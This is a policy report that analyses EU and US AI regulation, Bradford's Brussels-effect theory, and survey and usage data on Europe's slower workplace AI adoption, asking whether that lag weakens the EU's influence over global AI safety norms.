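# Europe's slower AI adoption and its influence on global AI safety rules

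## European and American AI rules at the end of 2026

The European Union (EU) has the world's most detailed law on artificial intelligence (AI), the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), adopted in 2024. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers of large AI models for breaking it. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. By most workplace measures, people in the EU use AI less than Americans do. The United States has no general federal AI law.

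Opinions differ on whether a region that has been slower to adopt AI can shape how companies elsewhere test, secure and release advanced AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in September 2026 that the EU's rules put "Europe in the position to shape global efforts", according to eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026). European companies had feared that the AI Act would hold them back while they tried to catch up with American and Chinese rivals, and they won a delay to part of it.

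### Builders, users and rule-makers

The dispute involves three activities that do not have to go together: building frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), using AI, and writing the rules for it.

Advanced model development and large-scale computing are concentrated in a small number of countries, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI). *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites independent assessments from mid-2026 that placed the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones (those whose developers do not publish the model itself). It also reports that private investment in AI in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in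 Britain. Europe does better on publicly backed computing. Stanford HAI counts 44 state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018, compared with 41 in North America. But private owners hold most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity.

A region with no frontier AI developers can still be a large market for AI, and its government can set conditions on access to that market. Regulatory leverage here means a government's ability to change what companies do, at home or abroad, by setting such conditions. Low use of AI in the EU might therefore affect its influence even if the EU built no models.

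A government can write AI rules without having AI laboratories or customers, but its rules may have little influence abroad without them. Britain, which is in Europe but outside the EU, relies on its existing sector regulators instead of a single AI law. The EU's AI Act applies to British developers in the same way as to American ones. Figures for "Europe" often combine Britain with the EU. Stanford HAI puts European public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024 at about $3.7 billion, of which Britain accounts for $1.6 billion.

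### What the AI Act requires

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after three days of talks, according to the *Timeline* of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. The Act's duties generally get stricter as the potential harm grows. Most fall on the *provider*, the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. Some fall on the *deployer*, an organisation that uses a system in its work. A *system* is the finished product, such as a chatbot, and a *model* is the trained component inside it.

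Some uses of AI are illegal. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives as examples AI that manipulates people, AI that harms them by exploiting their weaknesses, and unfair scoring that puts their rights at risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law that EU officials call the AI omnibus, added two more bans that took effect on 2 December 2026. These ban AI that produces realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. The bans apply to ordinary image generators as well as purpose-built "nudification" apps if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against them.

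High-risk systems are legal but must meet many conditions. Some are stand-alone systems in sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit. Others are safety parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices or lifts. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), in *MARLA*, list what the provider must arrange: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They also point out that experts have not agreed what score would count as compliance for many of these properties, including bias and robustness, so much will depend on individual assessors' judgment. The omnibus narrowed the category somewhat. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety part, unless its failure would endanger health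 and safety.

Transparency duties apply more widely but are less demanding. A chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. Deepfakes need a label, and AI-generated content needs a machine-readable mark so that software can detect it.

The rules that most affect frontier developers apply to models, regardless of how they are used. Under the Act, a *general-purpose AI model* is one that can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products. Every provider of one must document it for authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A *systemic-risk model* is a general-purpose model capable enough that its provider has extra duties on evaluation, security and incident reporting. The provider must also address risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's list of these risks includes chemical,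 biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the AI itself. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The omnibus also made it the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A developer that sells both a model and a chatbot built on it therefore deals mainly with one EU regulator. National authorities supervise most other systems.

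### Who must obey, and what disobedience can cost

Under the current text of the Act's scope clause, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the law binds any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. It also binds foreign providers and deployers that sell nothing in the EU if their system's output is used there. For example, a recruiter in New York who ranks job applicants with an AI tool and sends the ranking to an employer in Lyon comes under the Act. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies in scope.

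The Act exempts military, defence and national security uses, AI that serves only scientific research, and research, testing and development before a product reaches the market (testing in real-world conditions is not exempt). The exemption for development matters a good deal for frontier AI. On its plain wording, a company that trains a model in California and keeps it for its own researchers there has no duties under the Act until it brings the model to the EU.

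The AI Office's powers of on-site inspection are also narrower than the law's reach. For the systems it supervises, its staff may enter business premises in the EU, copy records there and question employees. If the laboratory is in San Francisco, the Office has to rely on information requests, remote inspection and orders for access to the system. It can enforce these with fines and by restricting or prohibiting the system's sale in the EU.

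The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*. A company with worldwide turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million, even if only a small part of it came from Europe. So low AI use in the EU does not reduce the maximum fine much. A company can avoid future fines by complying or by leaving the EU market, and low AI use reduces the sales it would lose by leaving.

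The table combines these ceilings with dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The 7% ceiling for banned uses comes from the compliance guide agentliability-eu.pages.dev, and the ceiling for high-risk and transparency duties comes from the copy of Article 99 at compliance-ai-h.pages.dev. The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies.

| Rules | Date of application | Maximum fine |
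|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | 2 February 2025; two further bans on 2 December 2026 | EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| General-purpose and systemic-risk models | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | EUR 15 million or 3% |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026; until 2 December 2026 for marking the output of certain older systems | EUR 15 million or 3% |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | EUR 15 million or 3% |
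| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | EUR 15 million or 3% |

The last two dates are new. Stand-alone high-risk systems were due to come under the rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and the whole Act was to apply by August 2027. The omnibus postponed these deadlines when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them, officially because technical standards and national authorities were running late. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, so at the end of 2026 the EU can enforce its rules on frontier models, but its rules on hiring software will not apply for another year.

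### The American side

Congress has not passed a general AI law. Prabhakar and colleagues describe federal policy as a mix of executive orders, existing agency powers, procurement, research programmes and technical standards, and say that state law supplies many of the binding rules. The best-known federal standard, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary.

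Executive orders are easy to reverse. In 2023 President Joe Biden signed an order requiring companies building the most powerful AI systems to give the government their safety test results. Donald Trump cancelled that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and days later signed another that called for removing barriers to AI development. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 contained more than 90 measures, most of them meant to speed up development.

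States have kept passing AI laws. California requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, while Colorado passed an AI law and then limited it (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*). The White House wants light national standards. In July 2025 the Senate struck a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill, and that December Trump signed an order meant to curb state laws. In June 2026 members of both parties in the House of Representatives proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). By September some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*), but Congress went into recess without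 passing a federal AI law.

Federal policy changed in 2026, but it relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. After developers released models capable of powerful cyberattacks, Trump signed an order in June that invites companies to let officials examine their strongest models for as long as 30 days before a wider release. No company has to take part. On 29 September, the heads of major AI companies signed a White House accord promising independent audits and board-level oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties, according to eNCA.

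The November midterm elections may change this, since Democrats are set to hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but sees an opening for a federal standard and closer ties to Europe. Trump could still veto any bill.

### The Brussels effect and safety norms

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term *Brussels effect* for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through the pull of its market, without treaties or coercion. EU governments had a similar effect in mind for AI. When the Council approved the AI Act in May 2024, it said that the law "can set a global standard for AI regulation".

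The *de facto* effect occurs when companies apply EU rules outside the EU although no law there requires it. A developer might write one set of safety procedures to satisfy the AI Office and also use it for customers in Brazil, because writing two sets would cost more. The *de jure* effect occurs when other governments write similar rules into their own law. The law firm Slaughter and May makes the same distinction when it asks whether the Act will influence regulation, or the behaviour of AI providers, outside Europe.

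Compliance alone does not count as either. If OpenAI follows the AI Act for its French customers, it is obeying a law that binds it, wherever its offices are. When a company's worldwide practice matches an EU rule, the EU can claim influence only if the rule changed what the company did. A developer that tested its models for dangerous capabilities before the Act existed may simply have continued.

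A *safety norm* is a binding or voluntary rule or practice on testing, security, release or incident reporting that AI developers actually follow. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents involving systemic-risk models is a binding norm if developers obey it, and the American system of early government access is a voluntary norm if they take part. By this definition, a voluntary practice that every frontier laboratory follows is a stronger norm than a legal duty that most of them ignore. The definition also excludes much of the AI Act, such as its rules on hiring software. If every country copied those rules, the Brussels effect would be large, but it would be weak evidence of EU influence on how developers test and release frontier models.

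## What theory predicts about market size, adoption and regulatory power

Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect, from her article *The Brussels Effect* (2012), explains why companies follow some EU rules worldwide and others only in Europe. *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version, gives five conditions for a government to set worldwide rules through its market alone. The government needs a large market, the capacity to make and enforce rules, and a preference for strict ones. It must regulate targets that cannot move away. Companies must also find it impossible, or not worthwhile, to split their products by region. If they can split them cheaply, the EU gets compliance only in Europe.

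### Bradford's conditions applied to frontier models

A large market gives companies a reason to comply with its rules, but how strong a reason depends on how much each company sells there. Bradford cites an EU law on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. It had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in the EU, while Japanese and Korean carmakers with large European sales adapted to EU rules.

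*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) gives the most detailed estimate of the EU's share of the world AI market, putting it at no less than 15%. A market-research firm's figures implied that Europe as a whole accounted for about 20% of AI spending. The Commission estimated the EU's share at 22% by assuming that it matched the EU's share of software, and the EU's share of world GDP was about 15%. All of these figures predate ChatGPT, and none measures sales of frontier models. The GDP figure is a safe minimum only if Europeans use AI about as much as their incomes would suggest, so slower adoption would make it less reliable.

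Regulatory capacity includes the power to punish and the expertise to write workable rules. The AI Act's fines give the EU ample power to punish, but its expertise is harder to judge. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that the Commission's first draft of the AI Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible for any large dataset. Badly designed rules cost more to follow, which gives companies more reason not to apply them outside the EU.

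Strictness matters because a rule changes nothing if another government's rule is stricter. Until the 1980s, the United States had stricter consumer and environmental standards than Europe, and European firms adjusted to them. Some of the AI Act's duties add more than others to what frontier developers were already doing.

The condition that a regulator's targets cannot move favours the EU. Consumers rarely leave the EU because a product has become more expensive, whereas investors can move their money in a day. A developer that still sells in the EU also cannot avoid the AI Act by moving its laboratory from Paris to San Francisco. Business customers are more mobile than consumers, although Siegmann and Anderljung expected the cost of moving to deter most of them. Developers can also launch elsewhere first and in Europe later. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no strong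 evidence that the AI Act had caused such delays, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the rules on models.

The remaining condition is what Bradford calls non-divisibility, meaning that a company cannot easily split its product or conduct between markets. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), she said that this condition does "the most analytical work" in the theory. Sometimes the obstacle to splitting is legal. In 2001 the Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which American authorities had cleared, and this ended the deal worldwide because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes the obstacle is technical, as when a company cannot reliably separate Europeans' data from everyone else's. Often it is cost. Dow Chemical made all its production comply with the EU's chemicals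 regulation because running two production processes would have cost more. A company may also keep one standard to protect its reputation, since customers elsewhere may resent getting a less safe product than Europeans get. These obstacles do not apply to DVDs, which distributors sell with regional codes, or to wages, which an employer can set country by country.

It is hard for a company to train separate versions of a frontier model for different markets, but much easier to vary the products it builds on that model. The theory therefore gives no single prediction for the AI Act.

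### Staying in the market and splitting the product

Siegmann and Anderljung break a company's response into two choices: whether to stay in the EU, and if so, whether to sell the EU version elsewhere too. In slightly simplified form, the company sells the EU version everywhere if

C − c > N − n − F − D

C is the revenue the EU version would bring in outside the EU, and c is the running cost of complying with EU rules there. N is the revenue a version that ignores EU rules would bring in, n is the running cost of following other countries' rules, F is the fixed cost of meeting those rules, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions. The company's EU revenue does not appear, nor does the fixed cost of EU compliance, which the company has already paid by staying.

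The following example is purely illustrative. A company earns V a year in the EU, before the cost of complying with EU rules. It has three options, with costs in millions of euros a year:

| Option | Cost | Cost if EU rules also slow sales elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Apply EU rules worldwide | 300 | 700 |
| Make an EU-only version | 450 | 450 |
| Leave the EU | V | V |

If V is 2,000 million, the company applies EU rules worldwide, because that option has the lowest cost, at 300 million. It makes the same choice if slow adoption cuts V to 1,500 million. If worldwide compliance instead costs 700 million, because it makes the product less attractive to customers in other countries, the EU-only version has the lowest cost at either value of V, and the company applies the rules only in Europe.

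Slower adoption therefore affects whether the company stays in the EU. It would leave only if V fell below the cost of the cheapest way to comply, which is 300 million in one case and 450 million in the other. Whether the rules spread beyond the EU depends on whether applying them everywhere costs less than splitting the product.

Adoption can still have an indirect effect, because the cost of worldwide compliance may grow with sales outside the EU. Suppose EU rules reduce the company's earnings elsewhere by 5%. If it earns 6 billion euros outside the EU, it loses 300 million, and one worldwide standard is still cheaper than an EU-only version. If it earns 14 billion, it loses 700 million, and the EU-only version is cheaper. The two options cost the same at 9 billion. So if AI sales grow quickly elsewhere and slowly in Europe, companies have more reason to apply EU rules only in Europe, even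 if their European revenue never falls. Siegmann and Anderljung conclude more generally that a larger market outside the EU makes it easier to absorb the fixed cost of a second version.

Rules that require human labour are also expensive to apply worldwide. Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators in 2021, and a company needs more moderators as it gains users. A written safety procedure costs about the same however many customers the company has.

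### Why duties before release are harder to split

Siegmann and Anderljung call the point at which a company starts to make separate versions of a product a *fork*. If a law requires a notice that the user is talking to a machine, the fork comes late in development, because the company can show the notice only to visitors with European internet addresses. Tesla limited its driver-assistance system in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

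If a European rule changes how a company must train its model, the company can offer a different version elsewhere only by training two models. It would then lose much of the saving from spreading one training run over all its customers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million to train, and the computing used to train leading models had been doubling about every six months since around 2010. A rule that made developers remove certain material from their training data would therefore probably affect users everywhere. If developers could meet the same rule by filtering the model's answers, they could switch the filter off outside Europe.

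Testing before release is hard to confine to one region because the results apply to the model wherever the company sells it. If a test for the AI Office shows that a model can help someone build a weapon, the company knows this about the version it sells in Texas too. Siegmann and Anderljung expected some companies to fix such problems worldwide, particularly if American courts might otherwise find that they knew of the danger. They also thought this could perversely lead companies to make their products differ on purpose, so that faults found in Europe would not count against them elsewhere.

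Security is similar, because copies of the same model contain the same *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Guarding only the copies that serve Europe would achieve little if a thief could steal the weights from a data centre in Virginia.

Companies can still limit some of these duties to the EU by staggering their releases. A developer could release a model in the United States in March, then carry out the EU's required evaluation before a European launch in June. The evaluation would come too late to influence the American release. Incident reporting is also easy to limit to the EU, because a developer needs one system to detect incidents but can send its reports only to the AI Office. Bradford adds that technical obstacles may not last, because companies have an incentive to invent ways around them.

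### What researchers predicted in 2022

Two early analyses went through the Commission's proposal part by part. Alex Engler was more sceptical than Siegmann and Anderljung, whose report came out two months after his Brookings paper, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. The table gives both analyses' forecasts for the de facto effect.

| Part of the proposal | Siegmann and Anderljung | Engler for Brookings |
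|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery | Likely where the requirements are new | A clear effect, though foreign companies, governments and standards bodies would help write the rules |
| Hiring and worker management | Plausible | Strong on international platforms, weak for locally built software |
| Government uses, such as policing and border control | Unlikely | At most an example to other governments |
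| Notices that the user is dealing with AI | Likely for some, but a weak effect | Worldwide on most websites, less certain in phone apps |
| Banned uses | Mostly unlikely | Mostly confined to the EU |
| Foundation models | Likely for some, if the law covered them and compliance changed their training | Not one of the provisions he examined |

They disagree mostly about how easily a company can sell different versions of its product in different markets. Engler contrasted a factory's conveyor belt, which is expensive to duplicate, with computer code, which is easy to vary. By his reasoning, a physical product containing AI is hard to vary because it is made on a production line. A hiring tool built separately for each client and language is easier to vary, so he expected its developer to follow the Act for European clients and choose which of the Act's requirements to apply for others. He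 gave LinkedIn as an example of software that is hard to divide by market, because its recommendation systems learn from a single worldwide network of users.

The last row matters most for frontier models. A *foundation model* is roughly what the final Act calls a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's proposal did not regulate such models directly. Siegmann and Anderljung thought developers might comply anyway, either because customers in high-risk fields would write the requirements into contracts or because compliance would help the developers' reputation. They also noted that developers could avoid the requirements by prohibiting high-risk uses, as OpenAI's terms for GPT-3 already did for deciding who gets credit or a job.

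Legislators later added rules for general-purpose models, so one of the two conditions for that prediction has been met. The other, that compliance changes how a model is trained, holds for only some duties. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought requirements on risk management, documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were more likely to spread than requirements to use local data, which would force companies to make separate versions of their products. The duties on systemic-risk models resemble those they considered more likely to spread.

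Both analyses also considered the de jure effect. Siegmann and Anderljung expected it mainly in countries that trade heavily with the EU and have no large AI companies to object. They thought California was more likely than Congress to copy EU rules. Companies that already follow EU rules worldwide may also lobby for similar rules at home, because those rules would bind their competitors.

### Crum's alternative: governments learning from each other

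The political scientist Ben Crum (2025) doubts that the EU, or any other government, will set the standard alone. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* applies Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of *experimentalist governance*, which describes what happens when several governments face the same problem, none knows which measures work, and none can dictate to the others. Each government tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what looks useful. Their rules may converge over time, or stay different where their circumstances differ. The EU and other governments would influence one another.

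Crum's case rests partly on the technology. He argues that customers can replace one AI model with another fairly easily, and that providers can sell different versions in different countries. He therefore expects the AI market to be more fragmented than the social media market, which a few platforms dominate. He also thinks AI companies have more reason to welcome regulation than earlier internet companies had, because they cannot on their own persuade the public to trust their products.

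He bases the rest of his case on the Act, which requires companies to assess and document risks but leaves many of the standards for later, so a government that wanted to copy it would find few finished standards in it. European standards bodies write the standards for high-risk systems and already coordinate with their counterparts abroad. For general-purpose models, the Act provides for codes of practice that companies, academics and civil society groups help draft.

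Crum's point about fragmentation fits AI applications better than frontier models, which a small number of companies build. Concentration may help EU rules spread because, as Siegmann and Anderljung note, a few dominant companies can all adopt the same standard without giving any of them a competitive disadvantage. Google and Facebook, for example, applied the EU's voluntary code on online hate speech worldwide. But Crum's argument about the open-ended rules for models is stronger. If companies' existing safety practices shaped the Code of Practice, a close match between the Code and what those companies do worldwide may be evidence of their influence on the EU.

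### How the lag could weaken or strengthen EU leverage

The theories above support two rival hypotheses about Europe's slower adoption. It may weaken the EU's regulatory leverage, or it may leave that leverage intact or even increase it.

Slower adoption could weaken Europe's leverage by reducing the revenue companies earn there, although the worked example suggests that a moderate shortfall would not drive a profitable company away. A lack of expertise may be a more serious problem. A region with few frontier laboratories has fewer people who have trained or tested a frontier model, so its regulator must recruit from a small pool or depend on what the companies choose to explain.

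Fear of falling further behind could weaken Europe's regulatory influence, because a government that blames its rules for slow adoption may soften them before any company threatens to leave. The Spanish think tank Funcas argued in *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) that postponing key parts of the AI Act would weaken the Brussels effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a risk that Europe would lose both its technological autonomy and its regulatory influence, but it blamed underfunding, fragmented markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure more than regulation.

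Stanford researcher Charles Mok argues in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that the Brussels effect is "relatively passive" because it works only if foreign companies want to sell in Europe. The United States and China, by contrast, use subsidies and export controls, and many countries want their own AI models. If the US government stops a company from selling a model to Europeans, the EU gains nothing by setting conditions on its sale.

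On the other side, the EU has few developers to protect. Batista Cabanas and Heinz (2026), in *AI power play*, count 40 American foundation models, 15 Chinese and 3 European. Strict duties on frontier developers therefore fall mostly on foreign companies, and fewer European ones lobby against them. But Mok notes that business and government figures in France and Germany have complained about the Act's burden on start-ups. Bradford also found that the EU has the strongest incentive to spread its rules abroad when European companies want their foreign rivals to bear the same costs. With few frontier developers, the EU has less of this support from companies.

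Demand for trustworthy products might also strengthen the EU's influence. Buyers often cannot tell whether an AI product is safe even after using it, and Siegmann and Anderljung argue that in such markets, credible safety rules can increase sales. If distrust is one reason Europeans use AI less, strict rules might even help close the adoption gap. Buyers outside Europe may value compliance too. In Australia and New Zealand, for example, the EU's product-safety mark already serves as a sign of quality. Other buyers may prefer a cheaper product with more features.

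The EU may also benefit from having rules where others have none. Once companies have paid to meet them, they have a reason to oppose incompatible rules elsewhere, and governments that legislate later have a reason to stay close to the EU's version. Mok thinks Europe could fill a gap left by the United States and considers the EU's market as important for AI as it was for earlier technologies. But a company that can cheaply make separate versions of its product for different markets can offer a less restricted one in countries that have no rules.

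If companies left the European market, that would support the view that slower AI adoption weakens Europe's leverage, provided they left because of AI safety duties and not because of privacy or competition law. EU-only versions of safety measures would also support it. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some companies responded to European technology rules by redesigning only the services they offer in Europe. A delay to the AI rules would be evidence if officials feared for competitiveness, but much weaker evidence if the technical standards were simply late. The view would also gain support if the AI Office lacked the skilled staff to check companies' claims.

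The opposite view would gain support if developers changed their testing, security or release practices worldwide after an EU duty appeared, and had not already planned to do so. Internal documents or dated changes to published safety policies could show this, but a statement of compliance with the AI Act would not be enough. The view would also gain support if the Commission enforced its rules against a leading American developer and the developer neither left the EU market nor created a separate European version.

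Comparing companies would help to separate the effect of adoption from that of the cost of maintaining a separate version for Europe. If revenue matters more, developers with few European customers should be the first to leave the market, much as American carmakers ignored the EU's rules on scrapped vehicles. If the cost of separate versions matters more, developers should respond to the same requirement in similar ways even when their European sales differ greatly, applying it worldwide when it affects training and only in Europe when it affects a product feature.

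## How far Europe lags in using AI: surveys and usage data

Estimates of Europe's lag depend heavily on what researchers count. Surveys of workers put the United States well ahead. Microsoft's estimates, which start from data its own software collects, put the United States behind France, Spain and several other EU countries. Neither measures what AI developers earn in Europe, which would matter more than the number of users to a developer deciding whether to stay in the EU market.

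### Matched surveys of workers and firms

The most careful comparison is *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), by five economists based in the United States and Germany. They put the same questions to workers in the United States, Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands, surveying about 5,000 people per country in May and June 2025 and about 3,000 per country in January and February 2026. The main question was "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and it followed a short definition that named ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. The American government asked about computers in the same way from 1984 to 2003.

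A survey company recruited the respondents online, which could favour people comfortable with technology. The economists weighted the answers to match each country's workforce. Their American figures for ChatGPT use were close to those from a survey that sampled home addresses and included people without internet access. They treat their results as a lower bound, because some people may not realise they are using AI, for example when a search engine shows them an AI-written summary.

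In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with an average of 32% in the six European countries. Rates ranged from 36% in Britain to 26% in Italy. The average for the five EU countries was about 31%.

The gap in working time is wider. Americans spent 5.2% of all work hours using AI, roughly double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy. The gap also grew between the two rounds, as the American rate rose by 3.6 percentage points and the German, French and Italian rates rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

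To compare companies, Bick and colleagues used surveys by the US Census Bureau and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. In early 2025, both agencies asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services. In the United States 7% said they did, compared with 4% in the EU, and Sweden and Austria were the only European countries ahead of the United States. The surveys are not perfectly comparable, because the Census Bureau asked firms of every size about the previous two weeks, whereas Eurostat asked firms with at least ten employees about their current use.

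### Where the 34% figure comes from

News reports often quote a larger gap between American and European companies. Desmarais's Euronews article *Why is Europe falling behind the US on AI adoption at work?* put the share of firms using AI for any purpose at an estimated 34% in the United States and 20% in the EU. The EU figure comes from a survey, but the US figure is a projection.

Bick and colleagues made the projection because the Census Bureau had not yet asked about uses outside production, such as marketing or accounting. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production, and the two rates are strongly correlated across countries (0.86). From this pattern, the economists estimated that in a country where 7% of firms used AI in production, 34% would use it for any purpose.

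After the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, only 17% of American firms said they used AI in any business function. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees, to match the European survey, raises that figure to 19% and lowers the projection to 30%. American firms are about 50% more likely than EU firms to use AI according to the projection, but no more likely according to the Census survey.

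Bick and colleagues suspect that the Census Bureau's figure is too low. Eurostat gives firms a list of eight technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, which may remind them of uses they would otherwise forget. When the Census Bureau tried a detailed list in the winter of 2023–24, it found that 8.8% of firms used AI in production, compared with 5.0% on its usual question, although the detailed version also covered a longer period. A survey of senior executives that the economists cite found far higher rates of 78% in the United States and 65% in Germany, where Eurostat's figure was 26%. *Mind the Gap* (2026), the economists' summary for general readers from the St. Louis Fed, leaves out the American firm survey because differences between the surveys make direct comparison difficult.

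### Causes of the workplace gap

Price is an unlikely cause. ChatGPT's standard paid plan costs $20 a month in the United States and about 20 euros plus tax in Europe, and the free version is available in all seven countries.

Bick and colleagues tested whether the two workforces simply differ. In every country, workers use AI more if they are young, have a degree, work in computing or management, or have a large employer. The economists measured how strongly each characteristic goes with AI use among Americans. They then calculated how much lower the American rate would be if the United States had, say, Italy's mix of workers and firms. In symbols, the part of the gap that this explains is

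(X_c − X_US) × β_US

X_c and X_US are the shares of workers with each characteristic in country c and in the United States, and β_US is the difference each characteristic makes to AI use among Americans. The rest of the gap is unexplained.

The average gap in this calculation, which pools both rounds, was 10.9 percentage points. Differences in workers and firms explained 6.1 points, or 55%. Occupation, industry and firm size accounted for two-thirds of the explained part, and age, education and sex for the rest. Adjusting for these differences eliminated Sweden's gap but widened Britain's, because Britain's mix of workers and firms favours AI use slightly more than the American one.

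The economists then added to their calculation whether employers encourage staff to use AI. In the United States, 48% of workers said theirs did, compared with 24% in France and Italy, according to Bick and colleagues' conference slides. Among workers given neither AI tools nor training, 47% of those who were encouraged used AI, compared with 10% of those who were not. With encouragement included, the calculation accounts for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six European countries and 67% in Britain.

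This is a correlation. Encouragement may lead people to use AI, but employers may also encourage it because their staff already find it useful. The calculation also doesn't explain why European employers encourage it less. *Discussion of Mind the Gap* (Sadun, 2026) lists regulation, labour-market institutions and skills as possible reasons, along with failings inside companies such as poor information and resistance to change. If a French bank never suggests that its staff try a chatbot because its lawyers worry about data protection, the calculation records the lack of encouragement but not the legal concern behind it. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the gap, if any, is due to regulation.

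Other evidence suggests that regulation plays some part, though probably not the largest. The economist Mert Demirer found that European firms' use of information technology fell by 20% relative to American firms' after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, began to apply in 2018. But in his *Discussion of "Mind the Gap"* (Demirer, 2026), he also notes that European shops adopted scanners and barcodes four to six years after American ones, so Europe was slow to adopt technology before any AI law existed.

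Comparisons between countries also limit how much of the lag EU rules can explain. Sweden and Italy are under the same EU laws, yet their rates of AI use differ by about ten percentage points. The AI Act does not apply to companies that use AI only within Britain, but British workers use AI about as much as Swedish and Dutch workers do. Britain still has similar data rules, though, having kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems did not yet apply anywhere when the surveys took place, although companies may have held back in anticipation.

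Bick and colleagues also asked non-users why they did not use generative AI. Europeans were more likely than Americans to say that they had not heard of it or that it was not useful for their job. Demirer puts the share who had not heard of it at about 12% in the United States and between 15% and 23% in the European countries. But employees may not know if their company provides no AI tools because of legal worries, so companies' own answers are better evidence about regulation.

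Eurostat asked firms that had considered AI but did not use it what had stopped them. According to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, 70% of these firms in 2025 said they lacked expertise, 54% were unsure of the legal consequences, and 53% worried about breaching data protection and privacy. Only 18% said that AI was not useful to them. Euronews (2026) reports the legal and privacy answers as shares of all EU firms, at about 8% each. These shares are lower because only about one firm in seven had considered AI and not adopted it. Roughly two-thirds of EU firms neither used AI nor had considered it, and legal doubts are unlikely to explain why.

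Demirer's survey evidence gives little support to the idea, raised in the previous section, that strict rules could increase adoption by reassuring distrustful Europeans. Trust in AI is also low in the United States, yet Americans use it more than Europeans do.

### Microsoft's estimates

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 31.3% of Americans aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. That put the United States 21st in the world, behind France (47.8%), Ireland (48.4%) and non-EU Norway (48.6%). The table compares Microsoft's estimates with the worker survey, whose French, German, Swedish and Dutch rates come from Desmarais.

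| Country | Workers using generative AI for their job, early 2026 (Bick and colleagues) | People aged 15 to 64 using generative AI for any purpose, early 2026 (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 43% | 31.3% |
| Britain | 36% | 42.2% |
| Netherlands | 36% | 42.1% |
| Sweden | 36% | 36.1% |
| Germany | 31% | 31.1% |
| France | 28% | 47.8% |
| Italy | 26% | 30.2% |

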